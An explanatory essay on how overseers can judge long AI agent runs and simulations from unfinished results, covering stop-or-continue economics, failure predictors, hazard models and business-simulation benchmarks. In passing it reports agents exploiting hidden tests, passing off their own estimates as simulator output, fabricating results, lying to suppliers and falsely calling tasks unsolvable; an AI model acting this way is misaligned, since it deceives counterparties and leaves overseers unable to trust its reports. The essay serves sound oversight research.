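# Judging long AI runs and simulations from their unfinished results

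## Unfinished runs, distant outcomes and the decisions an overseer must take

Judging an unfinished run means deciding what to do about a long automated process before anyone knows how it will turn out. Doctors have long faced the same problem in clinical trials, where they must decide from interim results whether to keep giving patients a drug. The problem has become common in artificial intelligence since companies began letting agents work for hours without a person approving each step. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to complete a task over many steps. Long computer simulations also raise the problem.

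A *run* is one complete execution of such a process; researchers usually call it a trajectory. The *overseer* is the person or group who judges the process and can continue, correct, stop or reward it. The overseer judges from the *prefix*, the part of the run that exists at the moment of judgement. A *checkpoint* is a point in the run at which someone reviews its intermediate results. (Engineers also use the word for something different, a saved copy of a model.) The *outcome* is the result the overseer ultimately cares about, and it may come long after the run ends. The *horizon* is the time, or the number of steps, between a judgement and the outcome it concerns.

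Suppose a research agent has 40 hours and 100 steps to find, test and write up a change in training method that makes a small language model learn faster. An overseer checks the run at hour 8, after 20 steps. The agent has reproduced the standard method and tried two changes. One had no effect, and the other seems to cut the training time by 1%. These first 20 steps are the prefix, and 32 hours and 80 steps remain. The overseer ultimately wants a method that still helps when other engineers use it on larger models, and finding that out may take six months. The horizon of her judgement is therefore about six months, and the rest of the run takes up only the first 32 hours of it.

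The example is invented, but its length is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The example is easier than real cases in one respect, because the overseer knows that 20 steps are a fifth of the run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents make up to 80 tool calls on each question in a set of hard web searches, and the runs averaged 31.6 steps. At step 20, an overseer could be a quarter of the way through a run that reaches the limit or nearly two thirds of the way through one of average length.

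### Simulations and automated work

These questions arise for both simulations and automated work. A simulation may model the climate, a society of people, or a deliberation in which artificial participants argue over a question for the equivalent of months or years. It produces a claim about the world, such as that rainfall will shift north or that people who thought longer would come to favour a certain policy. Automated work, such as research, coding or running a business, makes changes in the world, for example by altering someone's software or leaving a business with new customers and debts.

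The difference between simulating the world and acting in it matters most when an overseer is deciding whether to stop a run. An overseer who halts a climate simulation halfway loses computing time but can usually resume from a saved state. Halting an agent that runs a business leaves contracts half negotiated and orders half filled, and restoring a saved state can't undo the emails it has sent. However, the effects of acting in the world tend to be easier to see. An overseer can check whether the business makes money, while a wrong conclusion from a simulation may go undetected for decades.

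Research has features of both. The agent in the example is supposed to deliver a claim (this method trains models faster), but it spends money, edits files and occupies machines to get there, so its overseer has both kinds of worry.

### Four decisions

To decide whether to stop a run, an overseer needs to know its chance of success, the value of a success and the cost of finishing. The money already spent doesn't affect the decision. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, let agents spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If the run in the example had the same budget, spent evenly, it would have used $2,000 by hour 8 and have $8,000 left to spend. If a success is worth $40,000, finishing the run pays whenever the chance of success is above 20%, because 0.2 × $40,000 = $8,000.

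Suppose the overseer could instead start a new run that costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of success. The new run is worth 0.4 × $40,000 − $10,000 = $6,000 on average, and the old run matches that only if its chance of success is at least 35%. A run with a 30% chance is therefore worth finishing only if the overseer has no better use for the money. To decide whether to stop a run, the overseer needs to estimate its chance of success, the remaining cost and the value of the best alternative.

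To let the run continue, an overseer also needs some confidence that nothing very bad will happen before the next checkpoint. A high chance of success does not provide that confidence. In its predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. An overseer who considered only whether such a run would pass its tests would rate it highly.

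To correct a run, the overseer must know what is wrong, where it began, and whether her intervention will help. She can't learn any of this from an estimate that the agent has a 30% chance of success. Corrections are often worth making, though, because a run that looks complete can still contain faults. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, apparently completed assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to fix. If the overseer catches a faulty measurement at step 20 of 100, she can correct it before the agent builds another 80 steps on it.

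Rewarding is the most demanding of the four decisions, because the overseer needs to know how much particular steps were worth. In training, a reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely in later runs. Suppose that at step 12 the agent tested an idea properly and found that it failed, and that at step 17 it repeated a measurement until the number looked good. If the run still succeeds, rewarding all of it would strengthen both habits. The overseer therefore has to judge how much each step raised the value of the state, which is the average outcome expected from that state onward.

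Dead ends make an unfinished run hard to judge. METR interviewed two of the most active human contributors to the training-speed project on which it tested its agents. They had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so a failed experiment in the first eight hours is no sign of a bad researcher. The apparent gain of 1% at step 20 deserves more suspicion. The Decoder reports that in METR's test, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out on careful checking to be random noise, and that GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% over an entire run. METR's agents started from a method that people had already optimised heavily, so early gains may come more easily elsewhere. Still, an overseer who rewards step 20 for its 1% may be rewarding luck. That mistake would affect the runs of every model trained with the reward, not just the one run that a mistaken stop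 would waste.

### Why overseers do not simply wait

Money is the most obvious reason, since every further step uses computing time and often paid tools. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how its staff use agents, the median researcher's daily usage in October 2026 was $2,400 at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. If the overseer in the example had known at hour 8 that the run would fail, she could have saved four fifths of its budget.

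Harm is a better reason than money to review a run before it ends, since an overseer can budget for spending but not for a break-in. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in 2026 that were driven by autonomous agents. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers at step 30, a good result at step 100 does not undo the damage, and a review at the end comes too late to prevent it.

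Reinforcement learning, the method that strengthens rewarded behaviour, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. A developer who waits for the end of the example run gets one verdict on 100 steps after 40 hours. Running many copies in parallel produces more verdicts, but no sooner. If the developer waits six months for the real outcome, the model will probably be out of use before it can be trained on the result. METR added three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, to its public record of measurements between 4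 February and 10 April 2026.

Some outcomes are so distant that waiting for them means not deciding. Policymakers have to use a projection of the climate in 2100 well before 2100. With a simulated deliberation, an overseer may never learn from events what the right answer was.

### How long the tasks have become

If agents could manage only ten-minute jobs, an overseer could wait for each one to finish and lose little. Agents can now complete longer tasks, and the usual measure of how long is METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt each task several times, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and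 finds where the curve crosses 50%.

METR uses the word in a different sense from the one above. Its figure measures the difficulty of a task, not the wait between a judgement and an outcome or the time an agent spends working. METR notes on the website with its current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a 40-hour run, an agent may therefore be attempting a task that would take a person weeks.

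In the 2025 paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that this spread led METR's David Rein to call the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on reporting by The Decoder.

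Alongside that addition, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set take people 16 hours or more. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as an uncertain lower bound. METR had already called the set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

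METR's older tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Agents do worse on work inside companies. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses a threshold of 80% reliability instead of 50%. At that threshold, Mythos Preview can handle tasks of about 4 hours on METR's tests, but the figure for real work is around nine minutes inside Google and around 16 at OpenAI, after Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The adjustment is debatable, but it would have to be off by a very large factor to close the gap. An overseer who starts a 40-hour research run should therefore expect failure to be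 common.

### Measuring how well anyone foresees failure

If many runs fail, a predictor that estimates the risk of failure from a run's prefix would help. The predictor might be another model, a formula or a person. Researchers usually grade it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

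For example, a predictor might rate six runs at their 20th step, giving 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three that later fail and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three that succeed. Pairing each failed run with each successful one makes nine pairs, and the predictor gets a pair right if it rated the failed run higher.

| | Succeeded (0.7) | Succeeded (0.3) | Succeeded (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (0.9) | right | right | right |
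| Failed (0.6) | wrong | right | right |
| Failed (0.4) | wrong | right | right |

Seven pairs out of nine are right, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Dividing all six by ten leaves it at 0.78, although the predictor then gives even the run it rates riskiest a 91% chance of success. An overseer who wants to apply the 35% rule from the earlier example needs ratings that are accurate as probabilities, which AUROC does not test. Even if the original ratings are right on average, the rule works poorly here. It stops every run with a risk above 0.65, so it stops the failed run rated 0.9 and the successful run rated 0.7 but lets the other two failures run to the end.

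In practice, a developer chooses the threshold based on how many runs that would have succeeded it is willing to lose. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts runs that look unpromising, used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) while wrongly flagging 5% of such runs, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

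A predictor can also get a good AUROC by recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A predictor that could only tell those two groups apart would get a high AUROC without having learned anything from the prefix. Some researchers therefore report a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

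## How much an unfinished run can reveal about its end

Two runs can be identical up to step 20 and still end differently, because luck and the agent's later choices have yet to play their part. The most an overseer can work out at step 20 is the average outcome of all the runs that could follow from what she has seen. In symbols, this is

V(h) = E[outcome | h],

where h is the prefix and E[outcome | h] is the average outcome of runs that begin with h, each counted in proportion to its probability. V(h) is the value of the state at which the prefix ends. If the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(h) is the chance of success.

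Outcomes differ between runs, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) measures by how much. It splits exactly into two parts:

Var(outcome) = Var(V(h)) + E[Var(outcome | h)].

The prefix explains Var(V(h)), the variation in expected outcome between prefixes. The other term is the variation between runs that share a prefix, which depends on what happens after the overseer looks. Suppose that at step 20, half of the runs are in a promising state with a 60% chance of success, and half are in a poor state with a 20% chance. Overall, 40% of runs succeed, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both chances are 0.2 from the mean, so the explained part is 0.2² = 0.04, a sixth of the total. An overseer who sorted every run into the correct half would get an AUROC of only 0.71, and nobody could do better from those prefixes. A mediocre score may therefore mean that the runs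 are still undecided rather than that the overseer is bad at judging them.

The explained part can't shrink as the overseer sees more of the run. V at step 20 is the average of the values that the run might have at step 40, so between the two steps V moves up or down by an amount that averages zero. Those movements add to the spread:

Var(V at step 40) = Var(V at step 20) + the average variance of the movement between them.

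The added term is a variance, so it can't be negative. If the promising half of the runs has split into two equal groups by step 40, with chances of 90% and 30%, the explained variance rises from 0.04 to 0.085.

This guarantee holds on average, but a particular run can become harder to predict, for instance when its chance of success drops from 90% to 50%. The guarantee also assumes an overseer who makes perfect use of everything she sees. A real overseer may judge a run less accurately from 40 steps of logs than from 20 if she loses track of what is happening.

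### Two models of the 100-step run

The share of the outcome's variance that the first 20 steps explain depends on how the steps combine. Suppose the outcome is the sum of independent contributions from 100 steps, all with equal variance, as it might be if the research agent collected many small improvements. The first 20 steps then explain 20% of the variance, and the correlation between V(h) and the outcome is the square root of that share, √0.2, or about 0.45.

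A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the uncertainty about the final total. If each contribution has a standard deviation of 1 point, the total has a standard deviation of 10 points before the run starts and 8.9 points after the overseer has seen 20 steps. A run whose first 20 steps are one standard deviation above average has about a 69% chance of finishing in the top half of runs.

Now suppose that each of the run's 100 steps carries a 1% chance of a fatal error, and that the run succeeds if it avoids them all. The chance of success at the start is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 20 clean steps it is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, so the overseer has watched a fifth of the run and gained only eight percentage points of confidence. A fatal error is far more informative, since it takes the chance from 37% to zero. But if fatal errors look like ordinary steps, she learns nothing from the prefix.

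### Whether the risk falls as a run goes on

The fatal-error model assumes that an agent that reaches step 90 is as likely to fail there as it was at step 10. Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that the *hazard*, the risk that an agent that has not yet failed will fail at the next moment, is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, equal to METR's 50% time horizon. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* do not quite fit, because the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

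A falling hazard could produce that gap, and it would make an error-free start more reassuring to an overseer. Suppose the chance of success at the start is still 37%, but the risk of failure at each step falls with the inverse square root of the step number. Twenty clean steps then raise the chance of success to 55%, because about two fifths of the total risk has passed. If the risk at each step instead rises in proportion to the step number, the same 20 steps raise the chance only to 38%.

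Several analysts have fitted curves to METR's data and concluded that the hazard does fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord came to agree with them in 2026, but argues that the curves can't support the conclusion, because tasks differ in how risky they are. If half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 0.2% a step and the other half 3%, the hard tasks drop out as runs go on, so the survivors fail less and less often even though the risk never changes within any task. For an overseer who can't tell which kind of task she has, 20 clean steps in this mixture still raise the chance of success from 43% to 58%, because they make it more likely that the task is an easy one. An overseer who already knows how hard the task is learns much less from them.

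Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes at the short task should be more likely than one at the long task. Zhao found this pattern in METR's older data for five frontier models, which is evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. Human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty, which could create the same pattern. Zhao thinks experiments on the same task at several lengths are needed to settle the question. For now, an overseer shouldn't assume that the riskiest part of a run is over once it has survived the first fifth.

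### Mistakes that last and mistakes that do not

The more an early mistake persists, the more an overseer can learn from seeing it. In the fatal-error model, an error at step 20 means the run will fail. Suppose instead that the agent can repair three errors out of four. Its chance of success is then 78% at the start, and an error at step 20 lowers it only to 61%. Twenty clean steps raise it to 82%, a gain of four points, compared with eight in the fatal-error model. An agent that can recover is more likely to succeed, but an overseer learns less from its first 20 steps.

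The research agent could make either kind of mistake. If it introduces a fault at step 5 while editing the script that measures training time, the fault affects every later result, so an overseer who reads the script at hour 8 can predict a great deal. If it tries a poor idea on a separate copy of the code, it can delete the copy and lose only time. How often real agents switch between promising and failing paths has to be measured, and the section on automated predictors discusses this.

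An early commitment can also raise the prefix's share of the variance even if it isn't a mistake. Each step counts equally in the additive model, but if the choice of approach in the first 20 steps accounted for half the variance in outcomes, its correlation with the final outcome would be √0.5, or 0.71. Deadlines, contracts and hired staff all make the end of a run depend more on its beginning, while spare money and time weaken that dependence.

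### When to continue, stop or start again

The rule from the earlier example is to continue when p × B > c, where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit of a success and c is the cost of finishing. In the fatal-error model, with the same $100 a step and $40,000 for a success, p is about 0.45 after 20 clean steps, so p × B is about $17,900. Finishing costs $8,000, so the overseer continues.

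Finishing the run is also worth more than starting a new one. It is worth $9,900 on average, while a new run has a 37% chance of succeeding and is worth about $4,600. In this model, continuing a clean run is always better than starting over, because there are fewer steps left to pay for and fewer chances to fail.

Seeing fatal errors early saves money when an overseer has time to restart a run as often as necessary. If she finds out about them only at the end of a run, each attempt costs $10,000 and she needs 2.7 attempts on average, so a success costs about $27,300. If she sees each fatal error as it happens and restarts at once, an average attempt lasts only 63 steps and a success costs about $17,300, even though the agent is no better.

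The rule p × B > c stops runs too early when good information is available soon and at low cost, because it counts the full cost of finishing even though the overseer can usually reassess before then. Say the chance of success at hour 8 is 18%, so that p × B is $7,200 against a remaining cost of $8,000. Under the rule, she should stop. But four more hours, costing $1,000, would settle whether the apparent 1% gain is real. There is a 40% chance that it is. If so, the chance of success rises to 40%, and finishing is worth 0.4 × $40,000 − $7,000 = $9,000. If the gain is noise, she stops. Continuing to the next checkpoint is therefore worth 0.4 × $9,000 − $1,000 = $2,600, so she should let the agent carry on for now.

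### How errors grow in a simulation

An overseer may also want to know whether a simulation's result will match the real world, but a simulation that matches at first may not match later.

In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after a time T is δ × e^(λT). Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the overseer can tolerate, and solving for T gives

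T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose the temperature error in a weather model doubles every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. With an initial error of 0.1 °C and a tolerance of 3.2 °C, the forecast is useful for five doublings, or 10 days. Instruments ten times as precise would add only 6.6 days. To forecast 30 days ahead, the initial error would have to be about 0.0001 °C. With the original initial error, the simulation looks excellent at a checkpoint on day 5 because the error is still below 0.6 °C, but by day 12 the error is twice the tolerance and the forecast is useless.

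Chaos limits prediction less if the overseer cares about an average. Nobody can predict the weather on one day in 2100, but average rainfall over 30 years depends much less on the exact starting point. For an artificial society or a deliberation, researchers would have to estimate λ by experiment, starting pairs of runs that differ in one small detail and measuring how quickly they diverge. The formula also holds only while errors are small, because the difference between two runs stops growing once they have nothing in common.

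### Errors in a learned model

The weather example assumed a perfect model with an imperfect starting point. Many simulators are themselves imperfect, because their rules for how one state leads to the next are learned from data. An overseer could estimate V(h) by running such a simulator through the remaining steps. The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong the estimate can be.

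Let ε be the largest probability with which the model's next state can differ from the real one, and suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the model departs from reality at step t of a 100-step run, the rewards of the 100 − t steps that follow may all be wrong. Adding up the possible departures bounds the error in the total:

ε × (99 + 98 + … + 1) = 4,950 × ε.

With ε at 0.1%, the error is at most about 5 points out of 100. For a 20-step run, the same sum gives 0.19 points out of 20. The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so a horizon five times as long makes the bound 26 times as large.

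*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the lemma for discounted rewards, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. According to the survey, errors in the learned rewards do less harm than errors in the learned transitions. In the example above, misjudging every reward by 0.001 would put the total off by only 0.1. A second version of the lemma adds a term for the difference between the behaviour the model learned from and the behaviour it has to evaluate. An overseer who trained a simulator on last year's agents should therefore trust it less for an agent that behaves differently.

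The lemma gives a worst case, and for a poor model the simple sum can be impossibly large. With ε at 5%, it allows an error of 247 points in a total that can't exceed 100, because it keeps counting departures after the model has already left the true path. Counting only the first departure lowers the limit to about 80 points. Lobel and Parr generalized this refinement in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). Their bound is tight down to its constant factors and grows less than proportionally with the model's error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) interprets their result to mean that better analysis won't remove the dependence on the horizon, and that improvement has to come from how the model learns. Real errors may still be far below the bound, for example when they cancel out or when the system soon returns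 to the same state whatever happened before.

### What many runs show and miss

The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to run an *ensemble*, a set of runs that start from the same prefix with different random choices or slightly different initial conditions. The average of their outcomes estimates V(h), and their spread estimates how much is still undecided. If 30 of 100 runs succeed, the estimated chance of success is 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

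More runs reduce that standard error but do not correct a mistake that all the runs share. If a simulated economy omits bankruptcies, a thousand runs will produce similar results that are all wrong. Using several different models helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent, which they may not be if the models learned from the same data.

Small ensembles also miss rare events. If a fifth of runs collapse, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none that do. For real-world work, an ensemble is often too expensive or impossible. Ten continuations of the research run from step 20 would cost $80,000, and an agent that runs a real shop can't negotiate with the same supplier ten times from the same starting point.

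### Businesses that start well and then collapse

Researchers can cheaply watch full runs of simulated businesses, including runs that go wrong late. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to manage. Each agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It found suppliers on the web, ordered stock by email, set prices and sent a sub-agent to restock the machine, while an economic model generated customers' purchases. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock, and most models had five runs.

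Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The model o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended at $369. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 simulated days, 82% of the way through the run. o3-mini's net worth rose at first, then levelled off and fell as the agent kept paying the fee without selling anything.

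The failures usually began with a small mistake. An agent would assume that a delivery had arrived in the morning when it was due later that day, and its attempt to restock would fail. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the agents often turned to something unrelated and rarely recovered. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini started typing its tool calls as ordinary text and could not use a tool for about 1,300 messages. Backlund and Petersson doubted that long inputs alone caused the failures, because the day sales stopped had almost no correlation with the day the agent's memory filled up (0.17), and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

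These runs resemble the fatal-error model more than the additive one. Every delivery was another chance for a run to go wrong, so a profitable first month did little to prevent failure in the third. A bad start was much more informative. Four of the five runs by Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days without a sale, and an overseer could have stopped them almost at once. But stopping a run after a bad start would sometimes have been a mistake. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, produced hundreds of useless messages, and later found that the goods had arrived and made some sales.

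The best current models have largely overcome this kind of collapse. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder version of its original test, agents have a full simulated year, and suppliers may cheat them, deliver late or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515, and the company reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. These results are all well below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A high balance also does not rule out misconduct, since GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that it had never paid for.

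Most models still do badly at running more complicated businesses. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Research takes days or weeks to produce benefits, and mistakes show up later as lost customers and a damaged reputation. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and none of the models beat a simple rule-based program. Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Fable 5 at first but lost all its customers partway through, while Fable 5 kept its smaller base throughout. An overseer who compared customer numbers early on would have wrongly predicted that Opus 4.8 was the more likely of the two to keep its customers.

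An agent's bank balance partway through a run may be a poor guide to how the run will end. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on running a start-up for one year, where bad decisions compound through a growing payroll and clients who try to exploit the agent. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. The best predictor of success was how much the agent used its scratchpad, the only place it could keep information once older messages dropped out of its memory. An overseer could check the client list and the notes long before the money ran out, but the scratchpad finding concerns whole runs, and scratchpad use might be a weaker predictor at an early checkpoint.

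The same model's runs can end very differently, and an average hides this. For this reason, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which gave 18 models five simulated years each as online traders, reports a standard deviation beside every mean. It also counts bankrupt runs in the average. In *AhaBench* (2026), five runs of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in a simulated business ended with a mean of +$495. Two of the five went bankrupt, and the other three recovered after losses, some of them late in the year. Stopping every run that was losing money would have ended the three that recovered as well as the two that failed.

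## Criteria for judging an intermediate state, and how a review is done

Interim results such as a bank balance can mislead, so an overseer also has to look at how the agent reached its current state and what it can still do from there. For automated work, six criteria cover most of what an overseer can learn from the part of a run completed so far, but each can mislead.

### Criteria for automated work

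The easiest criterion to apply is the number of milestones reached. The overseer lists the intermediate results that a successful run must produce and counts how many exist. The count is evidence about the outcome because later work depends on these results. For instance, an agent that hasn't reproduced the standard training method can't measure an improvement on it. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, has 3 to 12 milestones per task, 6.1 on average, and reports both the share an agent meets and whether it meets them all. The two figures can differ widely, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of six milestones meets 90% of them on average but all six in only 53% of runs.

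Milestones mislead reviewers when an agent produces the right kind of file with the wrong contents. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks built with more than 250 industry experts, describes an agent that had to simulate plastic flowing into a mould. The agent set up the simulation correctly and submitted a results file, but some of the numbers were its own estimates rather than the simulator's output. It scored 0.476 out of 1. A reviewer who checked only that the simulation was set up and the results file was written would have given it full marks.

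The overseer judges the reasoning and evidence so far by checking whether the agent's conclusions follow from what it has observed. An unsound conclusion at step 20 can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Sun and colleagues used language models to classify the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and attributed 30% to a wrong strategy, 25% to a lack of specialist knowledge, and only 8% to bugs in carrying out the work. A reviewer who knows the field can often spot a wrong strategy before there are any results.

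Good presentation can be mistaken for sound reasoning, though. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), experts and a language model compared teaching materials made by three agents. The experts preferred Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, each in 34.2% of comparisons. The model preferred Gemini CLI in 47.8% and Codex in 33.1%, probably because it gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. Sound reasoning can also lead to a dead end, as the human researchers in METR's project knew.

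An agent that has found and corrected errors during a run has shown that it can recover, so a later mistake is less likely to ruin the run. Gupta and Chandwani counted 590 errors in 96 runs in which agents turned designs into websites. The agents corrected 70.3% of these errors. They fixed all 11 build errors, which come with precise messages, but only one of six configuration errors.

However, a higher correction rate did not mean a higher success rate. Codex corrected 74.0% of its errors and deployed a website in 21 of 34 runs, while Gemini CLI corrected 63.6% and deployed one in all 30 of its runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Codex lacked an automatic check that the other agents had. A run without errors provides no evidence about recovery. *DRACO* (2026), a method of training agents with rubrics, therefore scores each criterion −1, 0 or +1, and the grader gives error recovery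 0 rather than +1 if no error occurred.

An overseer can also ask whether the remaining uncertainty is shrinking, since a run's chance of success should move towards 0 or 1 as it approaches its end. Suppose one comparison of training times has a standard error of one percentage point, so an apparent gain of 1% means little. Averaging 16 independent comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.25 points, and noise would rarely produce an average gain of 1%. But if the timing script leaves out part of the training, all 16 comparisons contain the same mistake, and the agent becomes more confident in a false result.

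An agent's own statements of certainty are weak evidence too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, they said the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. An overseer who believed every such message might stop runs that could still succeed.

Reversibility matters because the overseer may be wrong about the prefix, and an agent that kept a clean copy of the code can still abandon a bad approach. For a whole society, reversibility means that people can still deliberate and change course. But an agent that never commits to anything also scores well on this criterion. If the research agent splits its last 80 steps among 16 ideas, each gets five, which may be too few to test any of them properly.

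Finally, the overseer compares what the agent has done with what it was supposed to do. Work outside the assigned task uses up the budget and can cause harm that nobody has prepared for. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites audits showing that autonomous research agents can fabricate results and drift from their announced plans. Some departures are useful, though. An agent that stops to repair a faulty timing script may seem to be drifting, but the repair protects every later measurement. An agent can also behave badly while staying on task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it exploited the hidden tests in its assigned tasks.

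### Criteria for simulations

A simulation can do well on all six criteria and still give a false picture of the world, so its overseer also needs to know how well it fits historical data that its builders didn't use to build it. A good fit to data they did use is weak evidence, because they may have adjusted the simulation until it matched. Language models make this problem worse because their training data may describe the events they are supposed to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulate households and firms to estimate indices of consumer confidence and business activity for months after the model's training data ends. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also recommends checking simulated societies against records of real ones, because agreement with an idealised mathematical model doesn't show that the simulated agents behave like people.

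A good overall fit can hide errors about individuals. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, filmed a shared office for 43 hours and simulated the five people who were there most. The simulated activities came closest to the real ones when the agents used statistics on how often people switched tasks and what they did at each time of day. But the same method broke the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too similar.

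Known constraints are easier to check early, because a single violation reveals a fault. For example, a simulated person can't be in two places at once, and money that one household spends has to reach someone else. *E2SIM* (2026), which simulates everyday life, uses a language model to judge whether events follow from earlier ones. The researchers tested the judge by planting errors for it to find, such as forgotten commitments. The judge's scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real people. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) shows how the two can differ. One city simulator was better than another at simulating where people went, but its more elaborate decision-making kept them at home too long and made the timing of their movements less realistic.

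Stability means that the main result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a slightly different starting point. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested stability with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They described the same strategic player in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only one point.

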